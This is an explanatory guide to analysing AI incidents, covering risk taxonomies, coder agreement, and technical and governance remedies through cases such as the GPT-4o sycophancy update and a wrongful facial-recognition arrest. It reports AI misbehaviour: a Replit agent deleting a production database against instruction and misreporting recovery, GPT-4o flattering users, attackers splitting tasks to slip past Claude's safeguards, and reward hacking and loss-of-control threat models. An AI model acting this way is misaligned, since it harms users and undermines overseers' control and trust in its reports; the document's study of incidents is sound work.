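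The number of categories can change a study's result. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. When they sorted the incidents into MIT's 24 subdomains, half belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The share fell to 42% when they used MIT's seven domains, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure.

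### One incident under four schemes

A British immigration case from Hoffmann's report shows how the labels can differ. Immigrants had to prove their English, and many took a test run by ETS. To catch people who sat the test for others, ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, but the reviewers still rejected more than half of the flagged tests and called the rest questionable. The government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

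| Scheme | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Other; unintentional; after deployment | The harm required both the software's flags and the reviewers' decisions |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Lack of capability or robustness (7.3), or overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) | The software was unreliable, and people relied on it |
| CSET mechanisms | Failure of human oversight | Reviewers did not act on an obviously abnormal result |
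| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | The software did not do what ETS wanted it to do |

Hoffmann chose the label in the third row, and the other labels are one reasonable reading of the case. A reader who saw only "malfunction" would probably want more accurate software, while one who saw "failure of human oversight" might want to change how people review the software's results. None of the labels covers the government's decision to cancel visas on this evidence, so a writer interested in the right to appeal would have to bring up that decision herself.

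Two coders can also label the same incident differently because one looks at the mechanism and the other at the consequence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts failures of AI systems into six classes, includes incidents in which a model invented legal advice or citations. The mechanism belongs in one class and the resulting legal liability in another. Both of the paper's coders happened to label these incidents by consequence, but the class definitions did not require it. A writer can avoid the problem by deciding before she starts whether to label the mechanism or the consequence, and by adding a secondary label when two fit equally well.

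### Instance, precursor or analogy

The writer has to say which risk a case concerns and how closely the event matches it. An instance is a case in which the feared harm happened. A precursor includes some of the steps that would lead to that harm. An analogy comes from a different kind of system and shares only a mechanism with the risk.

The writer can test whether a case is an instance of a risk by defining the risk first, then checking whether the event meets every part of the definition. One template, which Mengesha and colleagues designed for counting incidents over time, specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts and over what period. For the hospital, the question might be how many of the emergency patients ranked by an AI system suffer lasting harm after a wrongly low ranking in a given year. The man with heart damage matches every part. In the variant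 where a passing nurse rescues him, he matches every part except the harm, which Mengesha and colleagues would call a partial match.

To present a case as a precursor, the writer lists the steps that lead to the feared harm, marks the ones that occurred, and says what stopped the rest. The case of the rescued patient is a strong precursor because only luck prevented the last step. A faulty ranking in a laboratory is a weaker one because no patient was waiting and no nurse had the chance to catch the error. The steps that occurred must also be informative, either because people had doubted they could happen or because they make the later steps more likely. Without this requirement, any hospital's purchase of software would count as a precursor to a patient's death.

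When the case is an analogy, the writer names the mechanism that the two systems share and asks whether the differences between them would stop it from working in the AI system. In the Post Office scandal, officials trusted the output of ordinary accounting software and prosecuted innocent people. Officials could trust an AI system in the same way, and its errors might be harder to trace than a bug in accounting software. The scandal is a reason to look for this problem in AI systems, but only evidence from AI systems can show that it exists there.

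Whether a case is an instance of a risk or only an analogy for it depends on which risk the writer has in mind. The Tempe crash is an instance of an automated vehicle killing a pedestrian, but it is only an analogy for the risks of an AI agent running unattended in a bank.

### Small failures and catastrophic loss of control

People disagree most about which incidents are precursors when the feared harm is catastrophic loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. No such event has happened, so researchers argue over whether smaller failures, such as an agent ignoring an instruction and deleting a database, are evidence that one could happen.

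For such a deletion to lead to a catastrophe, the agent would have to break the instruction because training had given it a conflicting goal, not through a simple error. It would also have to hide what it did or resist correction, gain enough access that people could not stop it, and then do harm on an enormous scale.

The argument for taking the small failures seriously is that they may share a cause with the large one. Slattery and colleagues list two possible causes under their subdomain for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones (7.1). In reward hacking, a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits its training but produces unwanted behaviour in new situations. Either could make an agent break a minor rule today and lead a more capable one to seek power, so on this view, analysts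 who accept only clear instances would have no case to study until the catastrophe happened.

Sceptics reply that ordinary mistakes explain most of these failures equally well. An agent that loses track of an instruction lacks reliability (7.3), and developers may fix that as they improve their models. Nobody knows how many agents followed the same instruction without incident. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to their subjects.

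People in industrial safety have had a similar argument. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every major injury, there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure no one. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. But BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and falls had different causes from the explosion, so counting them was of little use in judging the danger of an explosion.

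The dispute is therefore about whether the small failures and the feared catastrophe have the same cause, and whether that cause weakens or strengthens as models improve. A single deletion is good evidence that a written instruction is not a reliable safeguard, but weak evidence about catastrophe, because a mistake would have produced the same result. The evidence about catastrophe would be stronger if more capable agents broke restrictions more often in repeated tests, did so when it helped them finish a task, and hid it afterwards.

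### A casebook of six incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state and estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) explains that the attackers divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The case illustrates misuse for cyberattacks (4.2) and also an attack on an AI system, because the group had to get past Claude's safeguards. It is not evidence of lost control, since people chose the targets, and it does not show that AI made the spying more successful than conventional tools would have. The main figures come from Anthropic's own report, which left out the technical details that other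 security teams would need to check them.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, which held live data. He had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test and production databases separate. The deletion is an AI failure, and the safest MIT label for it is "lack of capability or robustness" (7.3). Some readers may prefer the label for conflicting goals (7.1), but the public record does not show why the agent acted as it did, and its false statement about restoring the data could have been another error. The case also doesn't show how often such agents delete data, and much of the account comes from Lemkin's posts while he was using the product.

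The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a case of unfair discrimination (1.1). The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. It chose which applications to check using a risk model that treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Three of Hoffmann's mechanisms could apply: a biased system, officials who did not correct it, and a setting in which being flagged had severe consequences. The scandal does not show how much of the harm the model caused, because strict rules also allowed officials to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and investigators pursued some groups of parents without using the model.

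In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, paid about HK$200 million ($25 million) to fraudsters. According to the police, he had joined a video call in which deepfakes impersonated the company's finance chief and other colleagues. This is fraud and targeted manipulation (4.3). The mechanism is probably misuse, but without knowing which software the criminals used, nobody can rule out a tool built for fraud. Hoffmann's 48 unresolved incidents have the same problem. The case shows that a deepfake call can help persuade an employee to pay, but not how often such calls succeed or whether deepfake-detection software would have protected Arup better than requiring a second person to approve large payments.

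Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and US shares lost nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Most of the loss was recovered the same day. The event fits multi-agent risks (7.6), which include failures that spread from one system to the next. It fits Hoffmann's list less well, because each program could follow its rules correctly and still contribute to the crash. Most of the programs followed fixed trading rules, so the crash is only an analogy for today's AI agents. It also does not show that automation alone was responsible, because investors were already nervous, human traders also withdrew, and prosecutors later charged a trader whose fake orders had put pressure on prices.

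Petrol stations in Germany began adopting pricing algorithms widely in about 2017. Fernández Ashman and colleagues write that the algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. Stephanie Assad and other economists studying this market did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This again points to multi-agent risks (7.6), which include collusion. The finding doesn't show that anyone broke the law or exactly how the algorithms arrived at higher prices. The price rise also has no specific date or single victim, so it would be hard to enter in an incident database.

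| Incident | Risk type | Relation to the risk | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Misuse for cyberattacks | Instance | That the AI acted on its own initiative, or made the spying more successful |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | Lack of robustness | Instance; a weak precursor to loss of control | Why the agent deleted the data, or how often agents do so |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Unfair discrimination | Instance | How much harm came from the model and how much from the law and officials |
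| Arup deepfake fraud, 2024 | Fraud and manipulation | Instance | How often such fraud works |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Multi-agent risks | Analogy for today's AI agents | That automation alone caused the crash |
| German fuel pricing | Multi-agent risks | Instance, if the economists identified the right stations | An agreement between companies, or how the software raised prices |

Fernández Ashman and colleagues use the espionage campaign, the Flash Crash and fuel pricing to argue that the EU's draft reporting guidance wrongly assumes each incident involves one system and one occurrence. The Flash Crash and fuel pricing cases involved several systems, while the espionage campaign involved many small tasks that only did harm together. Labelling all three "multi-agent" would hide that difference.

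### How reliably people and models assign labels

Researchers test a scheme by having two coders label the same incidents separately. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 80% of incidents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

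The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared how two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, their agreement was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. The team then compared eight language models with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussion. For the EU risk level, four of the models agreed with those labels less than chance would predict.

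After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five schemes. This is a modest achievement where people disagreed so much with each other. The team also tested the model on the same ten incidents it had used to develop the clarifications, and for three of the schemes, changing a single label moves the score by ten percentage points. The MIT AI Risk Repository plans a larger study and will set aside some incidents to check later performance.

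Other studies report much higher agreement, but often under easier conditions. In *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled 2,285 incidents from a collection based on news reports, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.74. But they were reviewing labels that a language model had already proposed, so both may have accepted the same wrong suggestions, which would raise their agreement without making the labels more accurate.

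*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) classified incidents by the work tasks they involved. Two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.89, and a language model's labels had a kappa of 0.76 with the labels the researchers settled on. Changing the model's instructions raised this to 0.97, but that was measured on the same 100 incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* reports a kappa of 1.00 on 20 incidents, with a second coder whose work the paper cites. Two coders who agree on 90% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about one time in eight.

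Allmendinger and colleagues report the strongest result for models. Their main model reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. The kappa between that model and a second one was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, and 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed the system. Both are Anthropic Claude models and may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with the human coder is more informative. A single coder is still a limited standard, given how much MIT's two reviewers differed.

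Accuracy also varies by label. The model that Zhang and colleagues used for their full collection was right about timing in 94% of test incidents, about who caused the harm in 80% and about the EU risk level in only 54%. Nearly all incidents happen after deployment, so a model can score well on timing by almost always giving that answer. The model's F1 score for timing, a measure that can expose poor performance on rare labels, was only 0.34. Zhang and colleagues recommend using their labels to compare groups of incidents and advise against using them to judge individual ones.

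A kappa value is of little use for a case study, which concerns one incident. The writer can instead ask a colleague to label the case before seeing the writer's label or a model's, and report both labels if they differ. In the hospital case, if one person chose "AI failure" and the other chose "failure of human oversight", readers would learn that the case supports both.

### Tying each label to a passage

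Disagreements are easier to resolve when each label comes with evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues required their main model to give a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label. Mylius's tool stores a short justification for each decision so that readers can investigate mistakes. This is useful because his spot checks suggested that the tool's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

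A writer can do the same in a small table that lists the scheme and its version, the label, the passage, and a sentence connecting them. In the hospital case, the record showing that the new version treated a missing blood-pressure reading as normal would support "lack of capability or robustness." A nurse's statement in an interview that staff had stopped questioning the rankings would support "failure of human oversight." To use the label for conflicting goals in the Replit deletion, the writer would need a passage that indicates such a goal. Without one, she would have to drop the label or mark it as speculation.

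A quotation shows only that a label has some support. A company's statement may describe an incident as "misuse" because that puts the blame on the user, and a coder who quotes it adopts the company's view. Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong severity ratings, so his tool rates severity from a structured list of the harms without the commentary. A writer can similarly check the labels by giving a colleague only the passages and asking which label each one supports.

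## Deriving and testing technical interventions

After identifying the contributing factors, the writer lists measures that would remove each one, detect it or limit its effect. At the hospital, one factor was that the updated software treated a missing blood-pressure reading as normal. The vendor could remove this factor by preventing the software from ranking a patient without a reading. The hospital could detect it with a daily list of patients ranked without one. It could limit the effect by having a nurse re-examine everyone who has waited for 30 minutes.

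All three are candidate interventions, and the writer puts each through five questions:

1. Would it have stopped this incident?
2. Would it stop similar incidents?
3. What does it cost?
4. What new failure could it cause?
5. Who can apply it?

If the software had not ranked the patient and a nurse had then examined him herself, the hospital incident would not have happened. This change would also help other hospitals with gaps in their records, but not a patient whose badly fitted cuff gave a normal-looking reading. Nurses would have to rank more patients by hand. On a busy evening, one of them might type in an invented reading to get a ranking, and a false number is harder to spot than a blank. Only the vendor can change the software, so the writer should address the recommendation to them.

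### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

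OpenAI published two accounts. Within days, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the longer account, OpenAI added a signal for this update based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

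A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users' ratings:

total score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user rating

With a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66, but with a weight of 0.4 the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the ratings are the same. A developer who checked the model only at the lower weight would have seen nothing wrong.

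OpenAI checked the update in three main ways before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and these impressions, and released the update because users had responded well.

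The testers' warning sounds stronger in outside reporting. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Another excerpt, in The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails came before the April update, so withdrawing it could not have fixed whatever prompted them.

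It is harder to show that the update harmed users than that it flattered them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. That count isn't limited to the few days when the update was in use, so a case study should not present it as the number of people the update harmed.

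OpenAI's first list of remedies included changes to the model's training and system prompt, more weight on users' long-term satisfaction, and a choice of personalities. In May it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

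### Three measures under the five questions

The table includes a test of one measure of each kind. Dropping the new signal would remove a suspected factor, a sycophancy test would detect the problem, and a standing instruction would limit it.

| | Drop the thumbs-up signal | Test for sycophancy and block releases that fail | Instruct the model to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have stopped this incident? | Possibly, but other changes may have contributed | Probably, if the test was sensitive enough and OpenAI had set a failing score in advance | It would have reduced the flattery |
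| Would it stop similar ones? | Only where users' ratings cause the problem | Yes, whatever the cause, but not other unwanted behaviour | Partly, whatever the cause |
| What does it cost? | Useful information about bad answers | Staff time and delayed releases | Very little |
| What new failure could it cause? | Errors that users would have reported go unnoticed | Developers train models to pass the test | Cold replies to people in distress |
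| Who can apply it? | The developer | The developer before release; outsiders usually only afterwards | The developer, or a company that builds a product on the model |

Dropping the signal, which OpenAI named as a likely contributor, may leave most of the sycophancy in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy mostly starts before models are trained on human preferences. The study tested three small models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

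This is evidence that dropping the signal is not a general cure. It is weaker evidence about April 2025, when a model already in use became noticeably more flattering after an update. The three small models also learned from fixed sets of ranked answers, which may not favour flattery as much as ChatGPT users' ratings did.

Developers can run a release test without knowing which training change was responsible, but the test has to resemble real use. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) used a simulated user to put pressure on eight current models over five messages each. Of the sycophantic failures it identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them. Older tests can also become too easy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored at or near 0% for sycophancy on SycophancyEval, which the paper attributes to the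 test. But on a small sample from another benchmark, the same models often told both sides of a dispute that they had done nothing wrong.

The standing instruction is easy to add, and Pulipaka and colleagues measured its effects. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, in sycophancy scenarios from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in scenarios about acknowledging a user's feelings, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while the failure rate in the scenarios about feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A writer who skipped the fourth question would have missed these increases and recommended the instruction.

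A better instruction avoided most of the damage. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to be warm as well as accurate, Astra failed 8.2% of the sycophancy scenarios, and none of the four models they tried became colder. But they had tuned the wording by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

The release test has the strongest case of the three measures. It would not have been enough alone, because OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its testers. The company also needed a rule that a failed test outweighs good user ratings.

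### Whether sycophancy fell

OpenAI's own figures show a large drop in sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score on prepared conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users than GPT-4o did.

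These figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o version then in use, so the improvement is in addition to any gain from withdrawing the April update. But OpenAI designed the measure, trained the model to do well on a score for the same behaviour, and reported the result. The tests with real users are more persuasive than the prepared conversations because users bring up things the developer did not anticipate.

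OpenAI later extended this work beyond flattery. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. This work addresses a more serious harm than excessive praise, but the figure again comes from OpenAI itself.

Independent results are less encouraging and show that current models still give in to persistent users. In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, which failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios under ordinary instructions. About a third of those failures were severe. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these percentages do not measure how often models flatter people in everyday use. The team wrote two versions of each scenario and, where another model failed only one, kept that version.

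In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the one in their main experiment. Sycophancy was common but showed no clear upward trend. This is compatible with progress at one company, and OpenAI's measure and theirs may also capture different behaviour.

Their main experiment also complicates the link between flattery and harm. About 1,500 people made choices on subjects such as investing and giving money away, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot raised more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet on average people moved away from that leaning. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. The experiment shows that a lower sycophancy score doesn't by itself establish that fewer people were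 harmed, though it didn't test months of conversation or people in a mental health crisis, the cases that worried OpenAI's critics.

The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that OpenAI's models became less sycophantic after the incident, by the company's own measures, but it does not show which remedy worked. The change most directly connected to the improvement, using a sycophancy score in training, did not appear in that form in either list of remedies.

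### What organisations do after an incident

A writer looking for measures might start with how other organisations have responded to incidents. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) collected 9,705 news articles from the OECD's incident monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. It used a language model to extract every response mentioned in the articles, and 6,893 of them mentioned at least one.

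The team then compared these responses with an existing list. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* had sorted 831 recommended measures from 13 documents into four categories: governance, technical security, operational processes, and transparency. Testing and auditing was the most common recommendation, with 127 entries, followed by risk management with 125. Many responses in the news fitted none of these categories, so Popchanovska and colleagues added four more:

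- **Corrective and restrictive actions**, such as switching off a feature or pausing a release.
- **Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions**, such as lawsuits, investigations and fines.
- **Financial, economic and market controls**, such as compensation or a ban on buying a product.
- **Avoidance and denial**, such as rejecting responsibility or refusing a request to remove content.

They also added two types of response to the old categories: investigating the incident, and training or supporting the people affected. The language model could give each article up to five labels and assigned 23,994 in total. About 40% of these were for types of measure not already on the MIT list, so official guidance leaves out much of what organisations, courts and regulators do once something has gone wrong. This share is approximate, because the team checked samples of the labels while refining its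 instructions to the model but did not have independent coders label a fresh set of articles.

The frequency of a response is poor evidence that it works. One article in the collection had a headline saying that the YouTube Kids app was "STILL showing disturbing videos", yet the study counts all nine of YouTube's responses in that article as mitigations, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and stricter enforcement of its rules.

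Companies may also prefer responses that are quick, cheap or visible to reporters. Suppose 200 hospitals respond to a ranking error by emailing a reminder to staff, and 20 change the software to withhold uncertain rankings. If the error recurs at 50 hospitals in the first group (25%) and one in the second (5%), the reminder is the more common response but fails more often. Press reports from the week of the incident would show how many hospitals chose each response, but not how often the error recurred.

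Denial is the clearest example of the problem, because it can be a frequent response without reducing harm at all. The study is still a useful source of candidate interventions. A writer who had thought only of retraining the model would see from its list that an organisation can also restrict a feature or compensate the victims. She would then have to apply the five questions to those ideas.

### How MITRE ATLAS connects attacks and defences

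Security researchers have a more systematic way of deriving interventions from cases. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. According to an introduction from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, ATLAS has four parts. Tactics are an attacker's goals, and techniques are the methods for reaching them. Case studies break an incident down into techniques, and each technique has its own list of mitigations.

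An analyst can therefore start with a case, identify the technique used at each step, and look up measures against it. For example, one ATLAS case, listed in slides by MITRE Engenuity (2024), is about software packages that chatbots invent. Programmers build software partly from packages that other people have published. A chatbot sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, and an attacker who learned the invented name could publish harmful code under it. A programmer who followed the chatbot's advice would then install the attacker's code.

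The case might suggest a remedy specific to chatbots, such as training the model to invent fewer package names. Looking at the step where the programmer installs the package suggests a broader remedy, in which the programmer's employer allows only packages that somebody has checked. That would also protect a programmer who mistyped a name or followed bad advice from a website. It would slow down work, but the employer could apply it without waiting for the chatbot's developer.

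The collection is growing. The training company EC-Council counts 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly updates, a faster process for analysing major incidents, and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter helps writers avoid describing an attack as common among criminals when researchers have only demonstrated it.

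ATLAS doesn't measure how much risk each mitigation removes, so a link between a technique and a mitigation is a reason to test the mitigation. ATLAS also covers only harm that involves an attacker. The GPT-4o update involved none, so an analyst wouldn't find flattery linked to mitigations in ATLAS.

### Patching the last failure

Critics of learning from incidents object that engineers fix the failure they have just seen but not the next one. A safeguard can overfit to an incident, much as a statistical model overfits when it matches the examples it was built on so closely that it predicts new ones badly.

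This objection has some force in the case of sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's system card, warns that training against one particular misbehaviour may teach a model to hide it better. It accepts that subtler flattery is a short-term improvement, but predicts that the approach will fail in the long term. Pulipaka and colleagues have a related worry that models could learn to satisfy their benchmark's scoring rules without becoming more honest if developers used its scores as a training reward. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark only for testing.

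In a later example, OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over a model's behaviour did not cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced stricter rules for pausing such tests only after the attack.

Comparing several cases can help a writer avoid overfitting. One check, borrowed from statistics, is to derive a measure from all the cases but one, then ask whether it would have helped in the one left out. A sycophancy test would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack. A broader rule, that developers pause a release or test until somebody has investigated any unexplained behaviour, might have helped in both the sycophancy case and the attack. The writer can then try this rule on the Tempe crash as the left-out case. Uber knew that some operators used their phones while driving, so the rule might have led it to suspend testing until it had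 better supervision. But managers could have regarded phone use as explained misconduct and continued testing, which suggests that the rule should also cover known problems that keep recurring.

Comparing cases solves only part of the problem. All three cases are failures, so they cannot show how often the rule would stop harmless work. Expert testers may have disliked other updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that paused a release whenever a tester had an odd impression would release very little. The writer also needs cases where somebody raised a concern and nothing bad followed, and cases where a similar rule was in place. Broad measures are also easier to agree with than to carry out. For example, "investigate unexplained behaviour" doesn't specify who decides whether an explanation is good enough.

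A narrow patch can still be useful. OpenAI had good reason to test for flattery after April 2025, since the same failure could return with the next update. But it would be a mistake to count that test as protection against failures it cannot detect.

### Measures beyond the model

Comparing cases won't help if every measure considered concerns the model. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* argues that such measures alone cannot prevent harm that arises from how people and organisations use a system. Only some of CSET's six mechanisms involve a model making errors. For instance, a minimum notice period for schedule changes might have given Starbucks' staff steadier shifts, but more accurate scheduling software would not have.

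CSET also objects to judging risk by a model's capability, because many recorded harms came from specialised systems with modest abilities. It acknowledges that this may change as general-purpose models spread. The pattern may also partly reflect past usage, since the incident collections cover many years when organisations mostly used specialised systems.

Deployment can also change how a general-purpose model behaves. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models with and without the software that turns a model into an agent. With that software, sycophancy rose by 12.8 percentage points on average and accuracy fell by 6.3. So even if a developer tests a model thoroughly, a customer could make it more sycophantic by building an agent on it. The customer would have to repeat the test on the finished product, because the developer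 may never see it.

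## Deriving and testing governance interventions

A company that builds an agent may have no reason to repeat the model developer's sycophancy test, and the developer can drop its own test when a deadline approaches. Governance interventions are rules and institutions that give organisations a reason to take precautions like these. They include laws, contracts, court settlements and the internal policies of a police force.

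To derive one from an incident, the writer first asks which rules applied at the time and what became of them. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's ranking system never found out that its update treated missing readings as normal. There are four possible explanations:

- The rule was missing. Nothing required the vendor to retest the system after an update.
- The rule was unclear. It required a retest after a "significant change", and the vendor considered this change minor.
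- The rule was unenforced. It plainly required a retest, but the vendor skipped it and nobody checked.
- The vendor obeyed the rule without effect. It retested the system on complete patient records, which could not reveal the flaw.

If no rule covered the incident, a new law would help. If a rule existed but was unclear, a regulator could define terms such as "significant change" without legislation. If the rule wasn't enforced, it needs inspections or penalties, because a second law with the same content would probably go unenforced too. If the vendor ran a useless test, somebody has to change what the test covers, because stricter enforcement would only produce more useless tests.

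The writer can then match the gap to an instrument.

| Instrument | When it fits | At the hospital | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Regulators and other users do not hear about failures | The vendor must report harmful misrankings | Companies read the definition narrowly or stop looking for failures |
| Audit | Outsiders cannot see whether anyone follows a rule | An independent firm checks the vendor's tests | The auditor checks only paperwork, or depends on the vendor for business |
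| Limit on use | One use is dangerous even when people are careful | The system may not rank patients with missing readings | Staff work around the limit |
| Liability | A company could prevent the harm, but others bear the cost | The patient can sue the vendor | Victims cannot prove what caused the harm |
| Licensing | The possible harm is too serious to wait for | A regulator approves the system before hospitals use it | The next update makes the approval out of date |
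| Emergency powers | Harm could spread faster than normal procedures work | A regulator can order every hospital to switch the system off | The order comes too late, or stops something patients need |

The counterfactual test works for rules as well as technical measures. When testing a rule, the writer should assume that organisations will do the minimum its wording allows, then ask whether the incident would still have happened.

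### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams is the first person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition match. In October 2018, somebody stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The following March, Detroit's police sent a still from the security video to the state police, whose software compared it with 49 million photographs and returned an old driver's licence photo of Williams as a possible match. The state police warned in capital letters in their report that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.

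A Detroit detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the video. The police got a warrant and arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

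One gap was the lack of a rule on which crimes could justify a facial recognition search. Detroit's civilian police board did not approve a policy on the technology until September 2019, six months after the search. That policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, so it would have ruled out a search over stolen watches.

The warning on the match report leaves another gap, because the detective could comply with its wording and still arrest the wrong man. He did not rely on the match alone, since he also had an identification from the line-up. But the software picks people who resemble the person in the video, so a witness who has seen the thief only in the video will tend to choose the same person, guilty or not. The line-up therefore largely repeated the software's match instead of providing separate evidence.

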